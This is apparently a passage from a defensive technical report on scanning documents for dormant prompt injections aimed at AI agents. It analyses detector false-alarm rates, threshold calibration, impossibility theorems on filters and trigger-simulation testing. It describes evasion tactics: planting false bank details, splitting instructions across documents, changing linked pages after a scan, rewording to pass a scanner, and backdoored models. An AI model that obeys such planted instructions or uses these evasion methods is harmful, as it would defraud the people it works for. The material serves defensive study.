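Szczepaniak and colleagues published false-positive rates for DeFuse that can be used to test the formula. They took 500 harmless documents of each length from one collection of e-mails and kept the threshold at 0.5. The last column shows the value of $p$ that would produce each measured rate.

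| Words | Windows | Harmless documents flagged (%) | Implied rate per window (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 8 | 17.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6 | 2.0 |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100.0 | – |

As document length increases from 100 to 1,000 words, the share of documents flagged rises from 31% to 98%, while the implied rate stays at about 2%. Length alone can therefore explain almost all of the rise.

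The formula is still approximate because neighbouring windows share 10 of their 15 words, so a phrase that sets off one often sets off the next. This concentrates false alarms in fewer documents than the formula assumes, so the true share of windows above the threshold is probably higher than 2%.

False alarms also add up when an agent reads several tool results in one task. Liu counted a task as blocked if a detector flagged any of the task's harmless results. The AgentDojo tasks averaged 3.5 results each. ProtectAI v2, a detector, flagged 30.1% of the results and blocked 69.1% of the tasks, while PIGuard flagged 29.5% and blocked 59.8%. The formula predicts about 71% of tasks blocked for both. This is too high for PIGuard, probably in part because its false alarms were more concentrated in certain tasks.

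### Using an e-mail threshold on longer documents

Szczepaniak and colleagues also set a threshold to allow about 5% false alarms on Enron e-mails, then applied it unchanged to other collections. They did this once with documents cut to 100 words and once with full-length documents, setting a new Enron threshold each time.

| Harmless documents | Median words | Windows | Flagged at 100 words (%) | Flagged at full length (%) |
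|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron e-mails | 200 | 38 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Hillary Clinton e-mails | 200 | 38 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Web pages | 212 | 40 | 6.3 | 17.7 |
| Wikipedia articles | 979 | 193 | 8.5 | 46.0 |
| Government reports | 6,690 | 1,335 | 5.5 | 83.9 |

The researchers attribute the failure at full length to the number of windows rather than the kind of text. This is convincing for the government reports. Their false-positive rate of 83.9% at full length implies that about 0.14% of their windows exceed the threshold, close to the 0.16% for the Enron e-mails, so their length is enough to explain the rate. The explanation is less convincing for the web pages, which had almost the same median length as the Enron e-mails but three times the false-positive rate. Some web pages may have been much longer than the median, but DeFuse flagged more web pages than Enron e-mails even at 100 words, so the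 kind of text seems to matter too.

Larger windows don't remove the problem. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven detectors on 683 private contracts and 510 public ones, mostly in pieces of 512 tokens. A typical contract had 13 pieces. The share of harmless contracts flagged ranged from none to all, depending on the detector. The two collections had the same median number of pieces, but the public one had more very long contracts, and Heimann and colleagues note that this alone could change a detector's false-positive rate. They also warn that people who send longer contracts may get worse service for reasons unrelated to risk. In the supplier example, a supplier with a long catalogue would have its files quarantined more often than one with a single-page price list.

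The kind of text can affect a detector's errors even when length doesn't. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2 had a high false-positive rate on harmless document text after its threshold had been set on direct prompts. The detector also missed attacks, and the paper rules out length as a reason because no document input exceeded 206 tokens. Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 1.0% of the private contracts, but in *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that it flagged 41% of harmless résumés and 95% of harmless e-mail threads. Those documents were synthetic, so the rates for real ones may differ.

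### Ten planted documents among 100,000

A threshold that gives the intended false-positive rate can still produce far more false alarms than true detections, because planted documents are rare. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 warning about the base-rate fallacy in network intrusion detection. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare attacks are.

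Assume that a company scans 100,000 documents and that 10 of them contain a dormant instruction. Assume also that its scanner performs as well as DeFuse did on unfamiliar wording, with 88.0% recall and a 4.7% false-positive rate. The expected numbers of finds and false alarms are

$10 \times 0.880 = 8.8$

$99{,}990 \times 0.047 \approx 4{,}700$

The scanner finds about nine planted documents and raises about 4,700 false alarms, so only one alarm in 535 is real. If we also assume that each alarm takes two minutes to check, reviewers need 157 hours to check them all. Better recall would hardly help, since even perfect recall would find only one more document. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

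Heimann and colleagues recommend alerting a lawyer to a flagged contract instead of blocking its review. But they warn that frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue, which weakens this safeguard. A reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of harmless price lists may dismiss the planted one too.

### Reducing the number of false alarms

The 4,700 figure is based on the scanner having the same false-positive rate at every document length. Suppose instead that the company uses one threshold set on e-mails, and that its documents are 80% e-mails, 15% article-length texts and 5% long reports. At the false-positive rates from the DeFuse test (5.8%, 46.0% and 83.9% respectively), the scanner would raise about 15,700 false alarms, 70% of them on the article-length texts and reports that make up a fifth of the documents.

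If separate thresholds for short, medium and long documents each gave a 4.7% false-positive rate, the total would fall back to about 4,700. A stricter threshold for long documents does not have to lower recall much. In the DeFuse test at 2,000 words, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any of the 500 harmless documents still caught 96.8% of those with planted instructions. That threshold was chosen on the test documents, and the planted wording was familiar, so recall on new attacks would probably be lower. A stricter threshold also requires the detector's scores to be spread out enough near the top, and DeFuse's scores on tool results were not.

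The company can also use different thresholds for different sources. Suppose 10,000 of the documents come from outside and include nine of the ten planted ones. The company keeps the threshold with the 4.7% false-positive rate for these. For the other 90,000, it uses a stricter threshold with an assumed recall of 50% and false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would then expect to find 8.4 of the ten planted documents and get 560 false alarms.

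This works only if the company classifies sources by who could have altered the document, not by how familiar the sender is. The planted price list came from a supplier the accounts department already knew, so it would have received the weaker check if existing suppliers were treated as trusted.

Some sources need their own rule because their harmless documents look like attacks. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested a small classifier on 2,386 harmless security documents, many of which quoted or discussed attacks. The classifier flagged 51.9% of them at the default threshold and 12.3% at a higher one. A company could send its security team's files straight to a slower check that can distinguish quoted attacks from real ones.

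A second reader, usually a language model, can check flagged documents from any source before a person sees them. If it confirms 95% of the planted documents it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the scanner's, it reduces false alarms from 4,700 to 94 and the number of planted documents caught from 8.8 to 8.4.

| Arrangement (all counts rest on the assumptions above) | Planted documents found | False alarms |
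|---|---|---|
| One threshold set on e-mails | 8.8 | 15,700 |
| Thresholds by length | 8.8 | 4,700 |
| Thresholds by length and source | 8.4 | 560 |
| Thresholds by length, with a second reader | 8.4 | 94 |
| Thresholds by length and source, with a second reader | 8.0 | 11 |

The table uses 88.0% for the scanner's recall except where the source rule lowers it. Szczepaniak and colleagues measured that recall only on 100-word documents, so the number of finds among long reports is especially uncertain.

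### How much a second reader can help

The second reader makes the largest difference in the table, but the independence assumption may not hold. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing, shows that the benefit shrinks as the two stages fail on more of the same inputs, and disappears if the second stage repeats the first one's mistakes. This is a particular risk when both stages use the same model with different prompts.

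Heimann and colleagues tested two models together on contracts. Claude Haiku 4.5 read every piece, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 checked whatever Haiku flagged. Haiku alone flagged 80.0% of contracts containing a harmless instruction to AI reviewers. When Opus checked those flags, the rate fell to zero, while recall stayed at 90.0%. The pair cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything. Two models from the same family can therefore make different enough mistakes for one to correct the other, at least on these contracts, whose attacks were immediate rather than dormant.

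The pair also raised no false alarms on unmodified contracts, but that result may rest on a small sample. Haiku's false-positive rate on the private contracts was 1.67%, which matches one contract in 60 but doesn't match any whole number of contracts out of 683. If the models read only 60 contracts, the pair's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%.

A second reader that checks only the documents a scanner flags can't recover a planted document the scanner missed. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) describes this limit in tools that search websites for vulnerabilities. An operator who adds a second reader can lower the scanner's threshold to catch more planted documents, since a false alarm then only leads to another reading. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system for blocking harmful chat exchanges whose first stage sends about 10% of traffic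 to a more accurate classifier. To save more computing time, the operator can set two thresholds and send only the documents that score between them to a language model, as in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

### Calibrating on one's own documents

To choose a threshold, the operator can reuse the harmless text collected for comparing scanners. Public text is a poor substitute because false-alarm rates can vary widely between types of text. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business e-mails, but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo results and 66.9% of harmless τ-bench results. Someone should read the highest-scoring documents in the collection, because a planted document that goes unnoticed could push the threshold too high.

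The operator then groups the documents by type and length, scores them, and sets each group's threshold at the score that the desired share of its documents exceeds. For a 1% false-positive rate on 2,500 invoices, this is the score that 25 of them exceed. *IdeaLens* (2026), which calibrates a detector of AI-written text, sets a threshold only where the target rate would give at least 25 false positives. The 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is 0.7% to 1.5% with 25 false positives in 2,500 documents, but 0.2% to 5.4% with one in 100. Under the 25-false-positive minimum, a department with only 500 long contracts could set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on them, but not for a 1% rate.

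The next step is to measure the false-alarm rate again on harmless documents that weren't used to choose the threshold. *SearchInject* (2026), which screens search results for planted pages, chose a threshold that quarantined 0.498% of its harmless calibration examples, just under its limit of 0.5%. It warns that the rate may not be the same on new examples. Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same harmless results used for the test, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

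The operator should record the threshold along with the detector's version, the window size, the file reader, and the date and contents of the calibration collection. If any of these changes, or if a new type of document is introduced, the operator should measure again. A software update can make a large difference. When Heimann and colleagues tested private contracts, ProtectAI v1 flagged 0.59% of them and v2 flagged 60.61%.

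Finally, the operator plants instructions in copies of the documents, measures recall on those copies at the chosen threshold, and reports it with the false-positive rate and the kind of documents tested. DeFuse's 88.0% recall, for example, was measured at a 4.7% false-positive rate on 100-word passages from Enron e-mails.

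## Knowing what a content scan cannot find

DeFuse's 88.0% recall applies only to the planted documents in its test, each of which contained a complete conditional instruction. An attacker can also plant a false fact, spread an instruction over several documents, change linked content after the scan, or reword the instruction to avoid detection. Better training data helps mainly with rewording. The other three are limits of the method, because the scanner never receives the information it would need to detect them.

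| What the attacker does | What the scanner lacks | Does better training data help? | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants a false fact | The true value | No | A comparison with a trusted record |
| Spreads the meaning over several documents | The other documents | Not while it scans one document at a time | A scan of everything the model is about to read |
| Changes linked content after the scan | The later version | No | A new scan at each retrieval, or a saved copy |
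| Rewords the instruction | Examples of the new wording | Yes, until the attacker rewords it again | Retraining, and checks that don't depend on wording |

### A false account number looks like a true one

Suppose the supplier's PDF contains no instruction, only a line saying that the supplier now uses a certain bank account. An honest supplier that changed banks would announce it in the same words, so a scanner that receives only the text must give the honest line and the false one the same score. It either flags both, which causes a false alarm for every real change of bank, or passes both and misses the fraud. Training the scanner on more examples can't help, because the document doesn't show who owns the account.

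Validating the account number doesn't help either. An International Bank Account Number contains two check digits that expose most typing errors, but a thief's real account has valid check digits too.

The agent may not detect the problem either, since it is only doing what the user asked. In tests by Li and colleagues with memory and skill files, agents saved the corrupted fact in 68.0% of runs and acted on it in 73.2% of those. They conclude that a defence has to check both the values an agent reads from its stores and the action it takes.

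They also tried a content check that used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to read each tool result and mark unsafe ones as untrusted. Across four models, the overall attack success rate fell from 31.8% to 19.8%. These rates combine corrupted facts with both kinds of dormant instruction, so they don't show whether the classifier caught any corrupted facts.

A comparison with a trusted record can catch the false account number, provided the attacker's text can't have changed the record. The supplier database doesn't qualify, because the assistant can edit it and may already have saved the false number there. A list that only finance staff can edit would be safer. When a supplier really has changed banks, the new number won't match that list either, so an employee has to confirm it, for instance by calling a phone number the company had on file before the PDF arrived.

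A scanner can still support this check by using a simple pattern rule to find every account number in an incoming document and holding any that don't match the list. The scanner only has to recognise account numbers, because comparing them with the list shows whether they are correct. The same approach works for e-mail addresses and delivery addresses. It can't catch a false claim about something nobody has recorded, such as a note that the supplier expects payment in advance.

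### Meaning spread over several documents

A scanner that reads one document at a time can miss an instruction whose parts arrive in separate documents. For example, a price list might refer to a supplier's "standard update", and a second file might describe what that update involves. Each file could look ordinary on its own.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a similar attack on filters for chat models, which they call a mosaic prompt. A user asks for the harmless parts of a malicious program in separate chats and then assembles them. If $w$ is the forbidden text, $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ are its parts and $S$ is the way they fit together, then

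$w = S(e_1, \ldots, e_n)$

The filter can judge every part correctly and still never see $w$. Greater accuracy on single parts therefore doesn't solve the problem.

In a mosaic prompt, a person who knows $S$ puts the parts together, but when the parts are planted in documents, the assistant has to do it. The attack is less reliable because the assistant must have all the parts in its context at once and connect them, particularly when the software retrieves only a few passages for each request. Glukhov and colleagues support their argument with worked examples but no measured success rates, so it doesn't show how often an assistant would connect the parts.

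Scanning every combination of documents in advance isn't practical. A collection of 100,000 documents contains about 5 billion pairs, which would take 58 days to scan at one millisecond per pair. Sets of three would take more than 5,000 years. The defender can instead scan the whole context just before the model reads it, when the parts are already together, but the warning then comes on the day of the approval rather than when the file arrives. A detector like DeFuse would need a different design for this, because it scores each window separately and would give each harmless-looking part a low score.

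*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a looser kind of split. A shared memory contains a dormant rule, a routine e-mail later supplies the trigger, and the agent's own permissions make the damage possible. The e-mail could pass any scan, because it is harmless to an agent without the rule. But the rule is a complete conditional instruction, so a scan of the memory could find it. In the full scenario, many agents destroy data at once. Matsuoka found no public report of such an attack up to 5 August 2026.

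### Content that changes after the scan

A scan result applies only to the version of the text the scanner read. The supplier's PDF might link to a web page with the current payment terms. That page could be harmless when the PDF arrives but contain a planted instruction nine days later, when the assistant opens it during the approval. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Shared online documents and tool descriptions have the same problem.

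A more accurate detector can't catch instructions added to a linked page after the scan, but the operator can change when the scan runs. One option is to save a copy of the page during the scan and let the assistant read only that copy. This is safe but unsuitable for anything that has to be current, such as prices.

The other option is to scan the page each time the assistant retrieves it. To avoid rescanning unchanged text, the software can store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and scan again only when the hash changes. However, false alarms add up over versions as they do over windows. If a page changes daily, the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless versions, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is about 26%. It may be lower in practice, since most of the page usually stays the same.

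The scan also has to examine the text that the assistant receives. A website can return different text to different visitors, so a scanner that fetches the page separately may not get the same text.

Matsuoka points out that a clean model or skill file can pass a company's checks before installation, and an attacker can still plant text in the agent's memory afterwards. Matsuoka therefore argues that neither scanning the model nor filtering prompts is enough alone, and looks for combinations of controls that block every route to the damage.

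### Rewording the instruction

Rewording is the one gap that training can narrow, because a reworded instruction is still in the document and a scanner could in principle recognise it. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested DeFuse on unfamiliar wording, using both their original sentence patterns and a second set with more natural phrasing. DeFuse caught 87.9% of the first and 88.0% of the second, so it hadn't merely learned the stiff grammar of the original patterns.

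The result was less stable when the researchers allowed no false alarms. Recall on the natural phrasing then averaged 35.2% over the ten divisions of the data, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Recall at that setting depended heavily on which phrases were in the training set.

Szczepaniak and colleagues have not tested DeFuse against an attacker who rewords the condition to evade it. They cite earlier work in which attackers defeated agent defences by adapting to them.

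The defender can add each newly discovered wording to the training data, but the attacker can then change the wording again. The 88.0% is an average over one set of phrases, so it isn't a guaranteed minimum against every attacker. The attacker's choices are somewhat limited because the assistant still has to understand the instruction. But wording that the assistant understands and the scanner doesn't can still get through, and the more capable the assistant is relative to the scanner, the more such wordings there are.

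### Cohen's argument and Rice's theorem

Computer scientists studied a similar problem in the 1980s, when they asked whether a program could detect every virus (a program that infects other programs). Cohen (1987) argued in *Computer Viruses* that a complete defence is infeasible in large classes of systems.

The argument about detection, which appears in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, is a proof by contradiction. Assume that a procedure $D$ can examine any program and always tell correctly whether it is a virus. Someone could then write a program $C$ that runs $D$ on $C$ itself and does the opposite of what $D$ predicts:

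$C \text{ infects other programs} \iff D(C) = \text{not a virus}$

The program $C$ infects other programs if the detection procedure $D$ classifies it as harmless, and infects nothing if $D$ classifies it as a virus. $D$ is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure can be right about every program.

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this limit to program behaviour in general. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that behaviour. Suppose, for example, that a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send an e-mail. For any program $A$, we could write a new program that first runs $A$ with its e-mail access blocked and then sends one e-mail. The new program sends its e-mail only if $A$ finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing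 had proved impossible in 1936.

Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to language models, which can receive programs and step-by-step instructions as text. Filtering such text by what it would do raises the same undecidable question. But they also point out that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real systems, which have limited memory and limited input and output lengths.

These results don't settle the matter for the supplier's PDF. The proofs rule out a procedure that is right in every case, but a scanner is allowed to reject harmless text. It could quarantine every price list that contains an instruction addressed to an AI system, without working out what the instruction would do. This would cause some false alarms, but neither proof determines how many there must be, and for price lists the number may be small.

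The other reason is that an assistant with limits on its context and number of steps is not an arbitrary program. With any randomness fixed, a tester could in principle run it on every possible later message and see whether the payload fires. This is impractical, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ possible ten-word messages, but that doesn't prove that no shortcut exists.

Evans (2017) draws a similar lesson for computer security in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. He writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends redefining the problem and looking for solutions that work well in practice.

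Cohen's argument has a practical counterpart. The program $C$ defeats the detector by running it first. A price list can't run a scanner, but an attacker who has a copy of the scanner can check a document against it before sending it. A buyer should therefore ask whether outsiders can obtain the scanner or test documents on it without limit.

### What the filtering theorems establish

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result that does apply to text of limited length, though it concerns filters on a model's output. Let $\Sigma^n$ be the set of all texts of up to $n$ tokens and $P$ the set that the filter permits. The proof makes three assumptions:

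- The model can re-encode its answer in any reversible way the user requests.
- The user may know how to decode the answer when the filter doesn't.
- An encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if its reader can decode it.

Under these assumptions,

$P = \emptyset \quad \text{or} \quad P = \Sigma^n$

In other words, the filter has to block everything or permit everything, because any text it permits could be a forbidden one in code.

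This strong conclusion assumes that the user is working against the filter. In the supplier example the employees are honest, and the assistant is the one that has to understand the planted text. If the attacker encodes the instruction, the assistant has to recognise the code or find an explanation of it in something it reads, and the scanner may be able to use the same clues. An encoded passage in a price list is also suspicious in itself. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no equivalent proof for input filters.

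Their result does not rule out filters that check a text's form instead of its meaning. A company could accept price lists only as tables of known product codes and numbers, and discard everything else. The tables could not contain an instruction, though a price could still be false. Such a filter would also discard honest delivery notes, making the assistant less useful. Glukhov and colleagues also recommend access controls, which limit what untrusted text can affect even when nobody detects an instruction in it.

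Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider filters on prompts, which are closer to an ingestion scan. Their main theorem starts with any model $M$ whose running time per token is at most proportional to a number $t$. It also assumes a source of harmless prompts with enough variety. It then establishes that an altered model $M'$ and a source of harmful prompts exist for which all of the following hold:

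- $M'$ responds to almost all harmless prompts exactly as $M$ does.
- The harmful prompts make $M'$ behave almost as $M$ would if it received the harmful request openly.
- For some fixed $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, no filter with a running time of $o(t^{\epsilon})$, meaning one that grows more slowly than $t^{\epsilon}$, can reliably distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

The filter's advantage over guessing is at most $\lambda^{-\Omega(1)}$, where $\lambda$ is the security parameter, a number that sets the strength of the cryptography. As $\lambda$ grows, the advantage shrinks at least as fast as some fixed power of $1/\lambda$.

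The theorem also depends on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message so that anyone can create the puzzle quickly but solving it takes a set amount of computation. The model in the theorem can do enough computation to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter can't. Most cryptographers consider a candidate from 1996 secure, but nobody has proved that it is.

The gap in computing power is realistic, since DeFuse needs about a millisecond for a short document, far less than a large model needs to process it. The altered model is less realistic. The theorem establishes that some model exists for which every fast filter fails, but not that fast filters fail for the models companies use. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency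 platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million. Their argument is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, but it isn't evidence that the accounts assistant has this weakness.

The theorem is more relevant to a company that downloads a model from an unknown source. Ball and colleagues assume that the model is untrusted, and someone who tampers with a model could give it unusual ways of reading prompts. They also prove stronger results for models that share a secret key with the attacker or publish a key that the attacker uses. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter with a feasible running time can detect the harmful prompts for these models, even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

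Rewriting suspicious text instead of rejecting it doesn't avoid these limits in general. Ball and colleagues extend the main result to filters that edit prompts, provided a suitable watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) can survive the edits.

The theorems leave several defences open, including a filter about as powerful as the model, which the main theorem doesn't cover. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with a trustworthy filter that powerful could use it in place of the model. The objection is weaker for agents, because a scanning model needs no tools. If planted text misleads it, it may approve a bad document, but it can't change anyone's bank details.

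The main theorem also doesn't cover detectors with full access to the model's internals, such as a probe on the assistant's own activations. It therefore doesn't rule out such probes, though they may still fail against a determined attacker.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for output filters, but only where the harm of an output is hard to judge. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. An unauthorised change to a supplier's bank details is easy to judge if the company has a trusted list, so the theorem is not a reason to avoid checking the assistant's actions.

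### The supplier's PDF in an easy and a hard version

Szczepaniak and colleagues are more optimistic about scanning, at least for conditional instructions. They attribute the poor results of released detectors mainly to a lack of suitable examples, which fits the large improvement after retraining. They also argue that a condition makes a planted sentence easier to detect by making it longer and giving it a distinctive structure.

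Szczepaniak and colleagues contrast two kinds of defence. Meta-SecAlign-70B, which stopped the immediate injections, still carried out 11.8% of the dormant ones. The retrained Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard did better on dormant instructions but worse on immediate ones. They therefore recommend using both kinds. However, their evidence for distinctive wording comes from one generator, and an attacker doesn't have to use its sentence patterns.

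In the easy version of the example, the PDF contains one plain sentence asking the assistant to replace the supplier's bank details when someone approves an invoice. That sentence contains both the condition and the payload, and a price list would not normally address an AI system. A scanner trained on dormant instructions would probably find it, and the 88.0% recall is a reasonable first estimate of its chance of doing so. The theorems have little bearing on this case. If the scanner misses the sentence, the likely causes are its training data, window size or threshold, all of which the operator can change.

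In the hard version, the PDF has an ordinary payment section with a new account number and a link to the supplier's terms. The account number belongs to a thief, and the linked page is still harmless when the scan runs. The text contains no condition or instruction, so the argument about distinctive wording doesn't apply. Retraining can't help, because honest price lists contain the same kind of section.

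The scanner fails here because it lacks facts about the world. The theorems don't explain this failure either, since they concern filters with too little computing power or too little access to the model. A scanner with unlimited computing power could still not determine who owns the account or what the page will contain next week. The company needs a trusted list of account numbers and a new scan when the assistant opens the page.

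An attack can also fall between these two versions, when the attacker puts a complete instruction in a PDF and rewords it until it passes a copy of the scanner. Szczepaniak and colleagues have no results for this case, and Ball and colleagues prove only that such an attack must succeed against some specially built model. A buyer can get better evidence by giving testers access to the scanner, asking them to reword instructions until they pass, and measuring how many of the passing versions still work on the company's own assistant.

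## Testing documents by simulating their triggers

Trigger simulation tests a document by observing what an assistant does after reading it. The tester gives the document to an isolated copy of the assistant with fake tools and invented data, then simulates the events that a dormant instruction might be waiting for. If the copy changes a supplier's bank details when an invoice comes up for approval, the tester has found the instruction without having to recognise its wording. Rewording an instruction to get past a scanner, which checks the document's text, therefore helps the attacker much less here, because the assistant still has to understand the instruction and carry it out for the attack to work.

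### Setting up the runs

The isolated copy needs the same model, standing instructions, memory software and list of tools as the real assistant, since these all affect whether planted text takes effect. The fake tools should return plausible results without reaching anything outside the test. The data should include invented secrets, such as an account number that appears nowhere else, so that the tester can spot them in an outgoing message.

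The tester gives the assistant a fixed, ordinary task, such as summarising the supplier's price list, and saves the state of the conversation and memory when the assistant finishes. The tester then starts many continuations from that state, each with a different possible trigger.

| What the tester varies | Values for the supplier's PDF | Where the assistant would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing phrase | "Thanks", "yes", "bye" | The user's next message |
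| Task | Approve an invoice, pay one, add a supplier | The user's next message |
| Date | The monthly payment run, any date in the PDF | The system prompt, a clock tool, the calendar |
| Identity | Clerk, finance director | The system prompt, an e-mail signature |
| Later retrieval | A question about the supplier in a new chat | The results of a memory search |

One continuation should contain no trigger, to show what the assistant does without one. The tester repeats every continuation several times and logs each tool call with its arguments, each write to memory or a skill file, and the assistant's reply.

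The tester then repeats the runs with a clean version of the document and compares the logs. If a scanner has flagged a passage, the tester can delete it. Otherwise, the tester doesn't yet know which passage to remove, but can replace the PDF with an older price list from the same supplier or a table with only the product codes and prices. Any call that occurs with the PDF but not with the clean version needs an explanation.

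If the PDF contained a corrupted fact, the comparison would show that the assistant pays a different account after reading it. A legitimate change of bank would have the same effect, so the company would still have to check its trusted list.

### How malware analysts found hidden triggers

Malware analysts have the same difficulty with programs that wait. They usually run a suspicious program in a virtual machine and record what it does, but a single run may reveal nothing. The Michelangelo virus, for example, delivered its payload only on 6 March.

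Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, dealt with this by tracking how a program used certain inputs, including the current time, files and network messages. When the program chose between two branches based on one of these inputs, their system saved a snapshot and let the program continue. Later it returned to the snapshot, changed the input so that the program took the other branch, and recorded what happened. For the Blaster worm, this revealed an attack on a website that a run in January would have missed, and the dates on which the attack would start.

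They tested the system on 308 malicious programs, 172 of which used a tracked input to choose a branch. In 151 of those, exploring the other branches increased the amount of code that ran by more than 10%. However, 42% of the programs still had unexplored paths when the system reached its limit of 100 seconds per program.

Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2007), in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, went further and calculated the trigger with a tool called MineSweeper. It treats the input as an unknown and collects the conditions the input must satisfy for the program to reach each part of its code. A solver then finds a value that meets those conditions. In their example, a program attacks only at 10:06 on 9 November. A tester who set the clock to a random minute of the year would have a 1 in 525,600 chance of seeing the attack. Brumley and colleagues call such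 guessing "hopelessly inefficient and impractical". MineSweeper found the triggers of four real programs in 2 to 28 minutes each.

A third approach looks for suspicious conditions instead of suspicious actions. Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues (2016), in *TriggerScope*, searched Android apps for sensitive operations that run only under very narrow conditions, such as after a fixed date or on receiving a particular text message. They reported a false-positive rate of 0.38% on 9,582 apps from Google's store and detected every program in a small set of malware. However, *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detector for Android Apps* (2021) reports that a reimplementation of the method, tested on more than 500,000 apps, produced too many false positives to be practical. Settings that reduced them also made the tool miss many sensitive operations. Ordinary business documents, like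 ordinary apps, contain many harmless conditions.

### What carries over to documents

Snapshots carry over well. The assistant needs to read the PDF only once for the tester to try fifty different replies. But continuations from one snapshot are not fully independent, because they all depend on what the assistant saved during that reading. Suppose it saves the planted text with probability $s$, and the saved text fires with probability $r$ in each continuation. Then $n$ continuations from one snapshot catch it with probability

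$s\,[1-(1-r)^n]$

which can never exceed $s$. With $s = 0.5$ and $r = 0.6$, eight continuations from one snapshot have a 50% chance of catching the instruction. Eight complete runs, each with its own first reading, have a 94% chance. A tester should therefore take several snapshots.

The simulated conditions should also be consistent. Moser and colleagues had to change every copy of an input in the program's memory, and every value derived from it, or the program could crash or follow an impossible path. Similarly, a tester who moves the date in the system prompt to 1 November should also change it in the clock tool, the calendar and the newest e-mails, or the assistant may not act as if that day has arrived.

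Fratantonio and colleagues point out that reaching hidden code is not enough to identify a malicious action, because that also requires information about what the app is supposed to do. For an assistant, the runs on the clean copy provide a rough version of that information.

MineSweeper's systematic search for branches does not work on a language model. MineSweeper had to examine only 2 to 14 checks in each of its four programs, but a language model has no separate check for the word "thanks". It processes every message with the same calculations, and a change in wording makes it more or less likely to carry out the payload, so nobody can list all the messages that would set it off.

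Planted text usually has to state its condition in terms the assistant can understand, so another language model can read the document and list every condition in it. The tester can then supply those conditions first. Malware analysts often lack this advantage. The listing step serves the same purpose as MineSweeper's solver, though it may fail if the condition is in a different document or on a linked page.

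If the condition is too obscure to reproduce, the tester can tell the isolated assistant that every condition in the document now holds. Brumley and colleagues similarly suggest skipping a program's trigger check and examining the code behind it when the solver can't calculate the trigger. The assistant would then also follow harmless conditional instructions, so this test shows which instructions a document contains but not how likely the assistant is to follow them in normal use.

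### How many runs a correct trigger needs

Even the correct trigger may not work every time. If it fires with probability $q$ in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$1-(1-q)^n$

To reach 95%, the tester needs

$n \ge \dfrac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$

When $q$ is small, this is about $3/q$. The values below come from the success rates that Szczepaniak and colleagues measured for dormant instructions.

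| Source of the rate | $q$ | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20, closing remarks | 0.596 | 4 |
| Grok-4.20, all triggers | 0.342 | 8 |
| Mean of seven models | 0.165 | 17 |
| Either Qwen2.5 model | 0.021 | 142 |

More resistant models need more test runs. A tester can't save money by using a more susceptible model, because an instruction that works on one model may not work on another.

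These values of $q$ are only illustrative. The 34.2% for Grok-4.20 is the share of 896 different cases in which the payload fired, not the chance that one document fires when a tester runs it again. Every case might fire about a third of the time, or a third of the cases might fire every time and the rest never. Eight runs per document would catch 96% of the planted documents in the first situation but only 34% in the second, where more runs wouldn't catch the rest.

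More generally, suppose $m$ documents have firing probabilities $q_1, \ldots, q_m$ with mean $\bar q$. The average chance of catching one satisfies

$\dfrac{1}{m}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-q_i)^n\right] \le 1-(1-\bar q)^n$

so differences between documents can only make the test less effective than the table suggests. To measure the real numbers, researchers would have to run each planted document many times.

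Repeating a test also reveals little if the model's settings remove most of the randomness from its output. In that case, testers should vary the wording of the request and the surrounding data between runs. Otherwise, the settings should match those of the real assistant.

### How fast the combinations grow

All of this assumes that the tester has supplied the correct trigger. Suppose the tester wants to try 365 dates, 20 closing phrases and 10 roles. There are

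$365 \times 20 \times 10 = 73{,}000$

combinations, and eight runs of each make 584,000. At an assumed 30 seconds per run, one document would take 203 days on a single copy of the assistant. Adding 15 tasks would multiply this by 15.

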